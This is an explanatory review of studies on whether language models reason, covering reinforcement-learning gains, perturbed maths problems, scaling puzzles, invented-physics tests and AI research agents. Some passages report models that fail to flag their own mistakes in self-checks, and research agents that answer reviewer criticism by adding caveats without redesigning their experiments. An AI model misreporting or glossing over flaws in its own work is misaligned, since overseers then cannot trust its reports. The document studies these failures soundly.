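Most of the models in these studies belong to the Qwen family, and the 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards* reports that Qwen's mathematics scores rose even when the rewards were random. Random rewards favour correct and wrong solutions equally on average, so they contain no information about which to repeat. The gain must have come from something else, perhaps because training made the model rely more often on habits it had already learned. A rise in Qwen's score after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the rewards, unless researchers also compare it with a version trained on random rewards.

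The other result, from *Reasoning or Memorization?*, is that signs of contamination suggest Qwen2.5 had seen problems from well-known mathematics tests during its initial training. Wen and colleagues had the same difficulty, as they couldn't tell whether the base model did well on the older tests because the problems were easy or because it remembered them.

Contamination weakens the evidence on both sides. A base model that has seen a solution will probably reproduce it at least once in 256 attempts, which makes its range look wider than it is. Reinforcement learning can then raise the score by making the model produce the memorised solution more often. The results on the 2025 AIME and on the artificial systems of calculation are more trustworthy, because the models are very unlikely to have memorised those problems.

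### When training extends what a model can solve

Differences in the problems and training methods explain some of the conflict between these findings. Reinforcement learning can only improve reliability on problems the base model already solves within a few attempts, and ordinary GRPO has nothing to reinforce when the model never solves a problem. New ability appeared when researchers got around this limit by training the model on single steps it could already do or by adding solutions from a stronger model.

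The amount of training may also matter. Yue and colleagues used 1,024 solutions per step, or about 460,000 over 450 steps, while DeepSeek used more than 5 million for R1-Zero. Training for longer isn't enough, since pass@256 fell steadily during Yue and colleagues' run. *ProRL* may be right that a model also needs more varied problems, but that is still a conjecture about why the earlier experiments failed.

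The effect of reinforcement learning varies widely between model families. When Cai and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning, pass@256 on MATH problems rose by 4.7 points for Qwen3-8B and fell by 18.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B. A conclusion based on one family may be wrong for another.

The distinction between reliability and new ability matters much less in practice when problems are long. Suppose a solution has 50 steps and training raises the success rate on each step from 80% to 98%. The chance of getting every step right rises from about 1 in 70,000 to 36%. The base model could in principle have found the solution, but nobody would have sampled enough attempts to see it or, without an answer key, had an easy way to recognise it.

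These findings may not hold for the strongest commercial models, which work on much longer problems than those in the experiments. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of this training use models with at most 32 billion parameters, because larger ones cost too much to train. Size may change the result. DeepSeek found that the method behind R1-Zero, which started from a base model with 671 billion parameters, did not work well on a 32-billion-parameter model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the base models behind their strongest systems, so outside researchers can't give them 1,024 attempts at each problem and compare the results with those of the trained systems. The experiments on open models show that reinforcement learning can raise scores without widening the range of problems a model solves, but they can't establish that this is all it does in the largest systems.

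## Does the skill hold when problems are changed or made longer?

Researchers change problems to test whether a model has learned a procedure or is relying on remembered patterns. A model that has memorised the solution to the cafeteria problem and a model that can subtract and add will both answer 9. If the cafeteria starts with 31 apples instead of 23, the right answer is 17, and only the model that can subtract and add will get it. A learned procedure should work for any numbers and whatever irrelevant details are added, whereas remembered patterns help only as far as the new problem resembles the old ones.

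Changing or lengthening problems is an imperfect test, because a model can have a procedure but carry it out badly, and a model with enough remembered patterns can handle a lot of change. So the kind of mistake a model makes is often more informative than the drop in its score.

### New numbers and irrelevant remarks

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the GSM8K word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models on these. Scores varied from one set of versions to the next, by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Most models also did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suspect that some of the original questions were in the training data.

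They also made the questions longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the cost of the call to $24. A second clause takes 25% off any bill over $10, which reduces it to $18.

The best-known altered problem includes a remark that makes no difference to the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

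| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems hardly affected the strongest models' scores. Even the drop for o1-preview could be due to chance, since a score of 96 out of 100 has a standard error of about 2 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a significance test that treats the original score as exact. Ivanova and colleagues objected that the test should allow for chance in both the original and the new scores, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the differences are not statistically significant if one accepts that argument.

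The effect of irrelevant remarks is much harder to explain away. These remarks lowered every score in the table by at least 15 points, and showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the remark often didn't help. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns rather than reason formally.

Some of the questions are more ambiguous than the one about kiwis. One asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader might reasonably leave out the donated ones. School problems also rarely include a number that isn't needed, so a model that has seen thousands of them has learned to treat every number as relevant. This explains the mistake about the kiwis, but the answer is still wrong because small kiwis count towards the total.

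The table is a poor guide to the models of 2026, because all the models in it date from 2024 or earlier, and o1-preview was already well ahead of the others on problems containing irrelevant remarks.

### Taking away the right option

In a multiple-choice test, a model may recognise the right option without working anything out. In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) prevented this by replacing the right option with "None of the other answers". Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Canberra. Once Canberra is replaced, the model has to reject the other three cities before it can choose the new option.

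Accuracy fell in all 16 models tested, by between 10% and 93%. Several large and widely used models scored below chance, so they must have favoured the wrong options over the new one, "none of the others", rather than guessed at random. They may have picked whichever option looked most like an answer, which would be a failure to reason about the question, or they may have learned that "none of the others" is seldom right, which would not.

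Accuracy dropped much less for recent models trained for reasoning, but a model's size did not reliably predict how far its accuracy dropped. Accuracy fell further on a public test than on a private one, which suggests that the models had seen some of the public questions. But translating the questions between English and Spanish made little difference. If the models had mainly memorised the wording, translation should have lowered their accuracy more.

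### Four puzzles that grow

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, another study from Apple, kept the rules of a problem fixed and made the problem bigger. They used four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs stands on one of three pegs. The player moves it to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour.
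- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

A program checked every move. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with $n$ discs takes $2^n-1$ moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles that number. Five discs take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

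The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds, though the reasoning models reached zero at a larger puzzle size.

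The models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the size where accuracy collapsed they began to write less, although most were far from their token limit. This drop was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early in its text and then went on to try wrong ones. On harder puzzles it found the right solution late, and on puzzles past the collapse it never found one.

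The models still failed at about the same size when the prompt spelled out the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, so finding the solution was not the main obstacle. The number of moves also didn't predict failure across puzzles. Claude nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. GPT-4's trouble with uncommon shift ciphers had a similar explanation.

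### How small errors add up

A sudden collapse looks like the failure of a method, but it can also happen when the method never changes. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability $p$ and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi in the fewest moves is then

$$p^{\,2^n-1}$$

| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
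| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right will look competent with eight discs but fail almost every time with twelve. Cutting its error rate from one move in a thousand to one in ten thousand raises its success rate with twelve discs from 2% to 66%.

This undermines an argument in a larger study of nine puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, take an abrupt drop in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching, because they assume that accuracy would decline gradually if a model followed an algorithm. But the formula above, which also appears in their paper, predicts a steep drop for a model that follows the algorithm and occasionally makes a mistake.

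A constant error rate doesn't fit the earlier results very well either. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight discs the first wrong move typically came around move 40. With an error rate of one in 40, a model would solve five discs less than half the time, yet Claude nearly always solved them. Claude also made its first mistake sooner with twelve discs than with ten. Individual moves apparently became less reliable as the puzzle grew, perhaps because the model had more discs to keep track of.

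*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes an experiment that varies how many opening moves a model must write for a puzzle that always has ten discs. This changes the length of the answer but not the size of the puzzle. The discs are numbered randomly instead of by size, so that the model can't recite a solution it remembers. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a formula for small random errors adding up.

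The same formula fitted a different task, choosing numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without choosing any two neighbours. From 3, 7, 4, 5, for example, the best choice is 7 and 5. The prompt described the algorithm in detail, so the models didn't have to find one.

*A model of errors in transformers* treats these results as evidence against a failure of reasoning. That is fair if reasoning means linking steps that follow from one another, but it is a weak defence if reasoning means applying a procedure reliably, as Linzen asks, because a model that makes a mistake every few hundred moves is unreliable whatever the cause.

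R1's errors don't come only from randomly sampling tokens. When Shojaee and colleagues had it always pick the most probable token, it solved none of the eight-disc puzzles, compared with 18.2% when it sampled randomly.

### Unfinished lists and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, and blamed the design of the experiments. In a Twitter user's rerun, a model had cut its list of moves short, writing that the pattern continued and that it would stop to keep the answer brief. An automatic checker counts such an incomplete list as a failure.

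The limit on output can't explain most of the failures, though. A move takes about ten tokens, so 64,000 tokens leave room for about 6,400 moves, enough for twelve discs. Most models failed before nine discs. Lawsen acknowledges this and argues that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much room they had. But stopping early doesn't explain an illegal move at around move 40 of 255. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which used up to eight discs, the models' answers were never cut off.

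Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, instead of the 32,767 moves. They usually got it right in under 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials for a firm result. The program is short. To move a stack, it moves every disc except the largest out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the rest back on top.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that models have probably seen such programs in training, so writing one reveals little about their reasoning. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The models could state the algorithm when asked, but they couldn't carry it out for hundreds of moves, and giving it to them didn't help.

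The objection to River Crossing is correct. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the models had scored zero on unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues now consider only the cases with fewer than six pairs, and point out that most of the models had already failed with three.

Lawsen makes a similar point about Blocks World. The prompt asked for the solution with the fewest moves, which is far harder to find than just a working one, even though the checker would have accepted any correct solution.

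### Reruns with other models

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only river crossings that have a solution. Gemini got as many as 100 pairs across with a boat that holds four.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because two pairs can row over and one pair can row back until everyone is across. The actors always stay with their own agents, so they never break the rule, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. Gemini had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where there are few safe ways to cross. It solved three pairs and a boat for two without much effort, although most of the models in the original study had failed at that. Evidently, a long solution isn't especially hard when the steps repeat and there is little to keep track of.

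On the Tower of Hanoi, however, output limits can't be the whole explanation. The researchers asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position before each request, so the answers were always short. Success still fell as they added discs, and Gemini was struggling by about eight. When two copies of Gemini took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four discs. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

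Utsho and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, at several levels of difficulty. The models still failed as the puzzles grew, but each failed in different places:

- On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini and DeepSeek got past the third level.
- GPT-5 Pro was far ahead on logic puzzles that ask which statements can be true together, and it solved them up to the sixth level.
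- DeepSeek was the only model to solve a Rubik's Cube at the sixth level.

A model with one general method for this kind of problem should not be the best at one puzzle and fail early at another. However, the study warrants some caution because it lists parameter counts for commercial models whose developers don't publish them, and it counts answers in the wrong format as failures.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem, and that it would be interesting to revisit the old results. Neither of these reruns included GPT-5.5 or anything later, so his claim still needs an independent test.

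In the same article, Kambhampati calls the point where a model can no longer follow the steps its "inference horizon". He thinks more examples and cleverer rewards have extended this horizon unevenly in newer models, mostly without teaching them the algorithm. A success at ten or twelve discs would fit both his view and Bubeck's. The way a new model fails on still larger puzzles would be more informative, since a model that has learned the algorithm should make isolated mistakes rather than lose track of the steps.

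### A million moves

The Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves. A model would need to average fewer than one mistake per 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of getting them all right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that MAKER, a system built around language models, completed a task of over a million steps without a mistake.

Small chances of error at each step add up over a long solution, but checking each step can greatly reduce them. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. If it tries each step three times and a program takes the majority answer, the error rate per step falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400. More attempts lower it further. This doesn't work if the model makes the same mistake every time, as it might on a step it misinterprets.

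A result like MAKER's comes from the whole system, not the model alone. Kambhampati and Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that the best AI systems work so well partly because ordinary software guides the models and checks their output. This matters a great deal when judging whether a model can follow a long procedure by itself, though not to someone who only needs the answer.

### A very small model and unfamiliar letters

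Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model can be sure which problems are unfamiliar to it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), a study from Arizona State University, avoids this difficulty because the researchers trained their own model from scratch. According to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, the model learned to transform strings of letters, for example by shifting each letter along the alphabet or by moving the last letter to the front, which turns APPLE into EAPPL.

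The researchers then changed the problems slightly. They combined rules that the model had only seen separately, gave it words of three or five letters after training it on four-letter words, and put meaningless symbols in the input. The model did badly on all of these. It tended to repeat a familiar sequence of steps, or to add and drop letters until the answer had the usual length. A little extra training on one kind of changed problem improved the model's answers to that kind, but not to the others. The researchers concluded that language models are "sophisticated simulators of reasoning-like text".

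Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters can't support such a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's R1 has about a million times as many. He also argues that the task involves only computation, while reasoning means choosing between several approaches. Real reasoning models change direction in the middle of a solution with words such as "wait", which a model trained on strings of letters never learns to do.

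His objection about size is convincing, particularly because other experiments had different results. Wang, Li and colleagues trained larger models on single operations, and the models then combined those operations. Even Feng and colleagues' small networks handled slightly longer calculations than they had trained on. So not all language models fail on new combinations and new lengths.

The objection about computation is weaker. Following a fixed rule on unfamiliar input is the kind of reasoning people most often expect from a machine, though it may not be the most interesting kind.

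The study also mentions a Google Gemini model that was asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year. It correctly identified 1776 as a leap year but then concluded that it was a normal year. The Decoder asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same question, and both solved it easily.

### Shortcuts in visual puzzles

Each visual analogy puzzle has a new rule, which is meant to stop solvers from relying on recall. The solver sees a few pairs of pictures, works out how the first picture in each pair becomes the second, and does the same to a new picture. Reasoning models do very well on one collection of these puzzles, but Quanta Magazine reports that a study by Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute traced some of this success to "surface-level 'shortcuts'".

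Suppose the rule is to keep only the largest shape, and in every example the largest shape also happens to be red. A model that keeps the red shape will get the examples right. It will get the test picture right too, unless the largest shape there is a different colour. Researchers can't tell from the score alone which rule the model used, so they have to ask the model for its rule or test it on pictures where the largest shape isn't red.

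### Do people do any better?

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a schoolchild who understood the mathematics would not be confused if the names in a problem changed. Much of the criticism of language models relies on similar comparisons with people, and Goedecke complains that nobody checks them. He says that people also use rules of thumb and get distracted by irrelevant details.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, the psychologists Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 language models the same short scenarios about everyday cause and effect. In one scenario, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The right answer is colder, because the soup isn't on the stove. Both people and models often got this wrong, although they did well when the soup was on the stove.

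The mistake is similar to the one about the kiwis. Somebody mentions a stove, so the stove must matter.

People chose the right answer 71% of the time. They were better at working out whether Ali was north or south of a distant city than of a painting, though the logic is the same. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the mistakes, because a second group of 70 people tended to repeat theirs when they saw a question again, and some defended their wrong answers. The Gemma model that matched people most closely tended to do worse on the same categories of question as people did, with a correlation of 0.89.

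Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside the models and found some neurons that respond to the content of a scenario, such as soup or a painting, and others that respond to its structure. The content neurons contributed far more to the resemblance between the models and people. Nobody can run this experiment on people, so the conclusion that people rely on pattern matching in the same way is inferred from the similar mistakes that people and models make.

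People are also sensitive to irrelevant details, but that doesn't excuse the models' failures on long puzzles. Someone with real discs can always see which one is on top, so a fair comparison would be with a person who has to write out 255 moves without any discs.

The more capable models' answers were also less like people's. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the scenarios right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, both well above the human average. These models may have learned better patterns, or they may rely more on the abstract structure of a problem. The experiments on neurons explain why some models make humanlike mistakes, but not how the strongest models avoid them.

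## Can these systems form new theories about the world?

The puzzles and word problems in the previous tests had fixed rules and known answers. Scientists often have to work out the rules, sometimes starting from an idea that most of their colleagues reject. Some critics think language models can recombine what people already know but can't carry out first-principles inquiry, which means starting from basic assumptions or causes, forming a new hypothesis and testing it.

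Two business-school researchers, Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, make the fullest case for this view. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A language model makes predictions from past data, so its output reflects what people have already written.
2. New knowledge often starts from a belief that the existing evidence doesn't support.
3. Such a belief leads people to run experiments, which create new data.
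4. So a system that only predicts from past data can't produce new knowledge, except by a fluke.

Felin and Holweg imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything published up to then. Nearly all of those texts put the earth at the centre of the universe, so if someone asked about Galileo's view that the earth goes round the sun, the model would describe it as a delusion. It would be more likely to endorse the astrology of Tycho Brahe, a famous astronomer whose writings on the subject were popular. They argue that the model would have no way to determine that Galileo was right and Brahe was wrong.

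### The example of flight

Felin and Holweg's main example is the aeroplane. By the late 1800s, people had been trying and failing to build flying machines for centuries. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly, so a machine carrying a person couldn't either. The physicist Lord Kelvin said he had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in the idea. In 1903, nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew, Samuel Langley's attempt failed in front of a large audience, and the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years.

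Anyone who matched their beliefs to this evidence would have given up on flight, but Wilbur Wright wrote that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". Felin and Holweg call this a data-belief asymmetry, which means believing more than the available evidence supports, or believing something it seems to contradict.

The Wright brothers studied why earlier machines had failed and decided that they had to solve three problems: lift, propulsion and steering. They watched birds too, but focused on how the wings moved in a turn rather than on the bird's weight. To study lift, they built a wind tunnel and measured wings of different shapes at different angles. They found that some of the figures they had from Otto Lilienthal, a German aviation pioneer, were too high. They knew which new measurements to make because they had a theory of what flight required.

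The Wright brothers' case illustrates well how a theory guides experiments, but it is a weaker argument for believing things against the evidence. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case where the unpopular belief was right, and that it is hard to tell such a belief from a delusion in advance. By their own account, the brothers also became more confident as they studied the mechanics of flight, so they were following evidence, though not the same evidence as LeConte.

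People also don't need to believe an idea to test it. If a test would settle the matter, it is worth running when

$$pV > C$$

where $p$ is the probability that the idea is right, $V$ is the value of finding that out, and $C$ is the cost of the test. Suppose flight is worth a million dollars, the tests cost a thousand, and a sceptic gives the idea a 2% chance. Then $pV$ is 20,000 dollars, so the sceptic should build the wind tunnel too. Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by how willing someone is to act on it, which would make this sceptic look like a believer.

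Their argument combines three claims: language models can't hold a view that most of their data contradicts, can't infer causes, and can't choose which experiment to run. Some of these claims could be true even if others are false.

### Holding an unpopular view

What a model says depends on its instructions as well as its training data. *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (Hunter, 2024), a reply to an early draft of that paper, gives an example. Hunter asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether an ordinary table is conscious, and it said no. After he told it that it was a creative scientist who developed theories about unexpected phenomena, it suggested that tables might have some basic form of awareness. He argues that models usually repeat the consensus because developers tell them to act as helpful assistants.

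Hunter's example refutes the literal claim, because the model did argue for an unpopular view. But doing so on instruction isn't much of an achievement. Given the same instruction, the model of 1633 could have defended Galileo, or any number of unpopular ideas that were wrong. A scientist needs a way to pick out the few unpopular ideas worth testing.

The thought experiment also equates the number of texts that make a claim with the strength of the evidence for it. A thousand textbooks that copy Ptolemy add no evidence beyond his own observations. Next-token training favours common claims, but the later training of reasoning models rewards correct ones.

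That training might not have helped in 1633, because the old system predicted the movements of the planets very accurately. Galileo's advantage was new data. He had seen moons circling Jupiter through a telescope.

### Inferring causes

Felin and Holweg also argue that systems built to find correlations in past data can't understand causes. A barometer shows the difference. Its needle drops before a storm, so a low needle is a good reason to expect one, but pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't bring on bad weather. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work they draw on,

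$$P(\text{storm}\mid \text{needle low}) > P(\text{storm}\mid do(\text{needle low})) = P(\text{storm})$$

where *do* means that someone sets the needle by hand.

This is a limit on passive observation, and it applies to people as well. Hunter makes this point and accepts that a model that can't act on its environment can't gain new knowledge about it. But a language model's training data includes people's reports of what happened when they intervened, so a model can learn from a book that moving the needle doesn't change the weather. In Studdiford and Lupyan's scenarios about everyday cause and effect, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 did better than people. So the claim is wrong about causes that people have already tested and described. To establish a new cause, a model will often need an experiment, as a person would.

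### Choosing an experiment

In a later magazine column, *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, Felin and Sako state that thinking counterfactually and intervening through experiments "cannot be automated". Hunter replies that an experiment is a sequence of actions, and that a model that learns to predict the next word could also learn to predict the next action.

The idea that these systems could form new theories was speculation in 2024, but models can now use tools to run code, search databases and in some cases start physical experiments. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) describe Denario, a system of cooperating AI agents that some of them helped to develop. They asked it to find the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity mathematically sound, and they report that it did so on its own.

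Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets. It succeeded with 14, and between 22% and 35% of its designs worked, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic says is typical. These are the company's own figures, but if they are right, they counter the objection that a model can only rearrange old data, since the lab results weren't in any training text.

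But in both cases people had already decided what to look for. The Wright brothers had to work out for themselves that lift, propulsion and steering were the problems to solve. Jimenez and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think AI is superb at exploring the "adjacent possible", ideas already latent in existing knowledge, while the best human scientists find new questions and new ways to frame a problem. They don't test this distinction. They also suggest perhaps the overwhelming majority of research papers explore the adjacent possible, so even if they are right, AI could do a great deal of science.

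Felin and Holweg accept that future systems might be able to do what they describe. Some of the evidence for the broader argument is out of date. Felin and Sako cite the ARC puzzles as simple tasks on which people far outperform AI. In these puzzles, the solver has to work out a new rule from a few examples. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original set in July 2026.

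### Finding the laws of an invented world

A model that explains real physics correctly may just be repeating a textbook. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, avoided this by describing worlds with different laws:

- In the first, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration ($F=mv$ instead of $F=ma$). A block moves at full speed as soon as someone pushes it and stops when the push ends.
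- The second follows Aristotle's physics, where heavy things fall faster and smoke rises because it belongs higher up.
- In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% a second.

The models received 10 to 12 observations in everyday language, with no mention of the laws. One observation from Decay World was that a weight on a spring swings 10 cm at first and 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, which fits because $10 \times 0.99^{100}$ is about 3.7. Each model had to find a small set of rules that explained the observations, restate them precisely, use them to predict new situations, and check its own work. Each stage ran in a fresh session, so the model could build only on its earlier answers. It also had to avoid a list of words from modern physics, such as "energy" and "momentum".

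Zhang ran five trials for each model in each world. The first number in each table cell is how many times the model found acceptable rules, and the second is how many times it passed the whole test, which did not include the final self-check.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 5, 3 | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Aristotle | 4, 2 | 5, 4 | 1, 0 |
| Decay World | 4, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |

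The overall pass rates were 6, 6 and 0 out of 15. But the models found the rules, which is the part most like forming a theory, in 28 of the 45 trials. Claude and GPT-5.5 found them in every trial of the first world. That counts against the claim that models can only repeat the majority view, since almost everything they had read about motion contradicted those rules. Gemini usually applied Newton's laws instead.

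In Decay World, the most common mistake at this stage was missing that springs, cooling cups, spinning tops and orbits all decay at the same rate. The models also had trouble applying the rule, getting the amount wrong in 23 of 60 numerical predictions, though never the direction of change. Zhang usually attributes these errors to the model assuming that energy was what decayed and working everything else out from that. A spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so if energy fell by 1% a second, the swing would fall by only about 0.5% a second and would be 6 cm after 100 seconds instead of 3.7 cm.

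The scoring was strict. A model failed the whole trial if it made one mistake at any counted stage, and mentioning a banned idea broke the rules even if the model rejected it. In Aristotle's world, Claude failed one trial because it predicted how a feather would fall in a vacuum, when the right answer was that a vacuum is impossible. It is hard to see how Claude could have inferred that from everyday observations.

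Each model had only five trials, so the differences between models may also be partly due to chance. The models couldn't ask for more observations, so the test doesn't measure whether they can choose a good experiment.

In all three worlds, the models usually missed their own mistakes in the self-check, which would make it hard for them to improve a theory. In trials where a model had made a mistake in the content of its rules or predictions, it reported no earlier error 67% to 83% of the time.

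### Predicting the results of experiments

To choose a useful experiment, a scientist needs some idea of what each one would show and how far to trust that prediction. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both abilities, using 405 experiments from physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments came from papers published after March 2025, so the models were unlikely to have seen the results in training. Each question described an experiment and what the researchers had measured, then asked for the outcome as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a short explanation.

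The 15 models predicted between 14% and 26% of the results correctly, and human experts predicted about 20%. The main difference was that the experts could better tell which of their predictions were likely to be right. Sehwag and colleagues asked both groups to rate how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on results they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

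An expert could therefore skip an experiment with a predictable outcome and spend the money on one whose result was uncertain. A model's ratings would not help with this choice. But the experts averaged only about 20% accuracy, so at most about a quarter of their answers can have come from the group with 80% accuracy, and even the experts could rarely rely on a prediction.

The models also had trouble identifying relevant background information. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on average when experts supplied relevant findings from earlier research, but often fell when the models wrote their own background notes. This supports Felin and Holweg's point that it is hard to know which data are relevant to a question. However, newer models may do better than the strongest ones tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

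### Six days on an open research question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to testing whether a model can choose its own experiments. They found two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. They gave an AI agent each paper's main question without its findings. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, and the original authors graded the result.

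The agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering without human help. Both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They did better on originality, scoring 3 and 2 out of 4.

The agents proposed approaches that closely matched the original authors' approaches, so their ideas were not the main problem. But they rejected those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. When automatic reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the experiments. Both finished with more than half the money unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

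The agents came up with hypotheses and designed experiments, which contradicts the claim that models can't do either. But they were poor at judging when an experiment had settled a question. They treated a failed test as a reason to drop the idea, even when the test was weak, whereas the Wright brothers looked into why other people's machines had failed.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues chose these graders because they knew the subject in depth, whereas blind review at AI conferences is unreliable. Two committees that reviewed the same NeurIPS submissions disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second attempt at one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with more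 papers and newer models.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had identified an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's scientists had given AI agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked them to search gene databases for interesting new ones. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for one of the enzymes. Anthropic said its AI had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own".

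Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group hadn't published its findings but had discussed them with Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre had shared with Claude a draft of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. His group had also told Claude about its analysis of data from a 2022 experiment, which Anthropic's agents later used as evidence too. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models.

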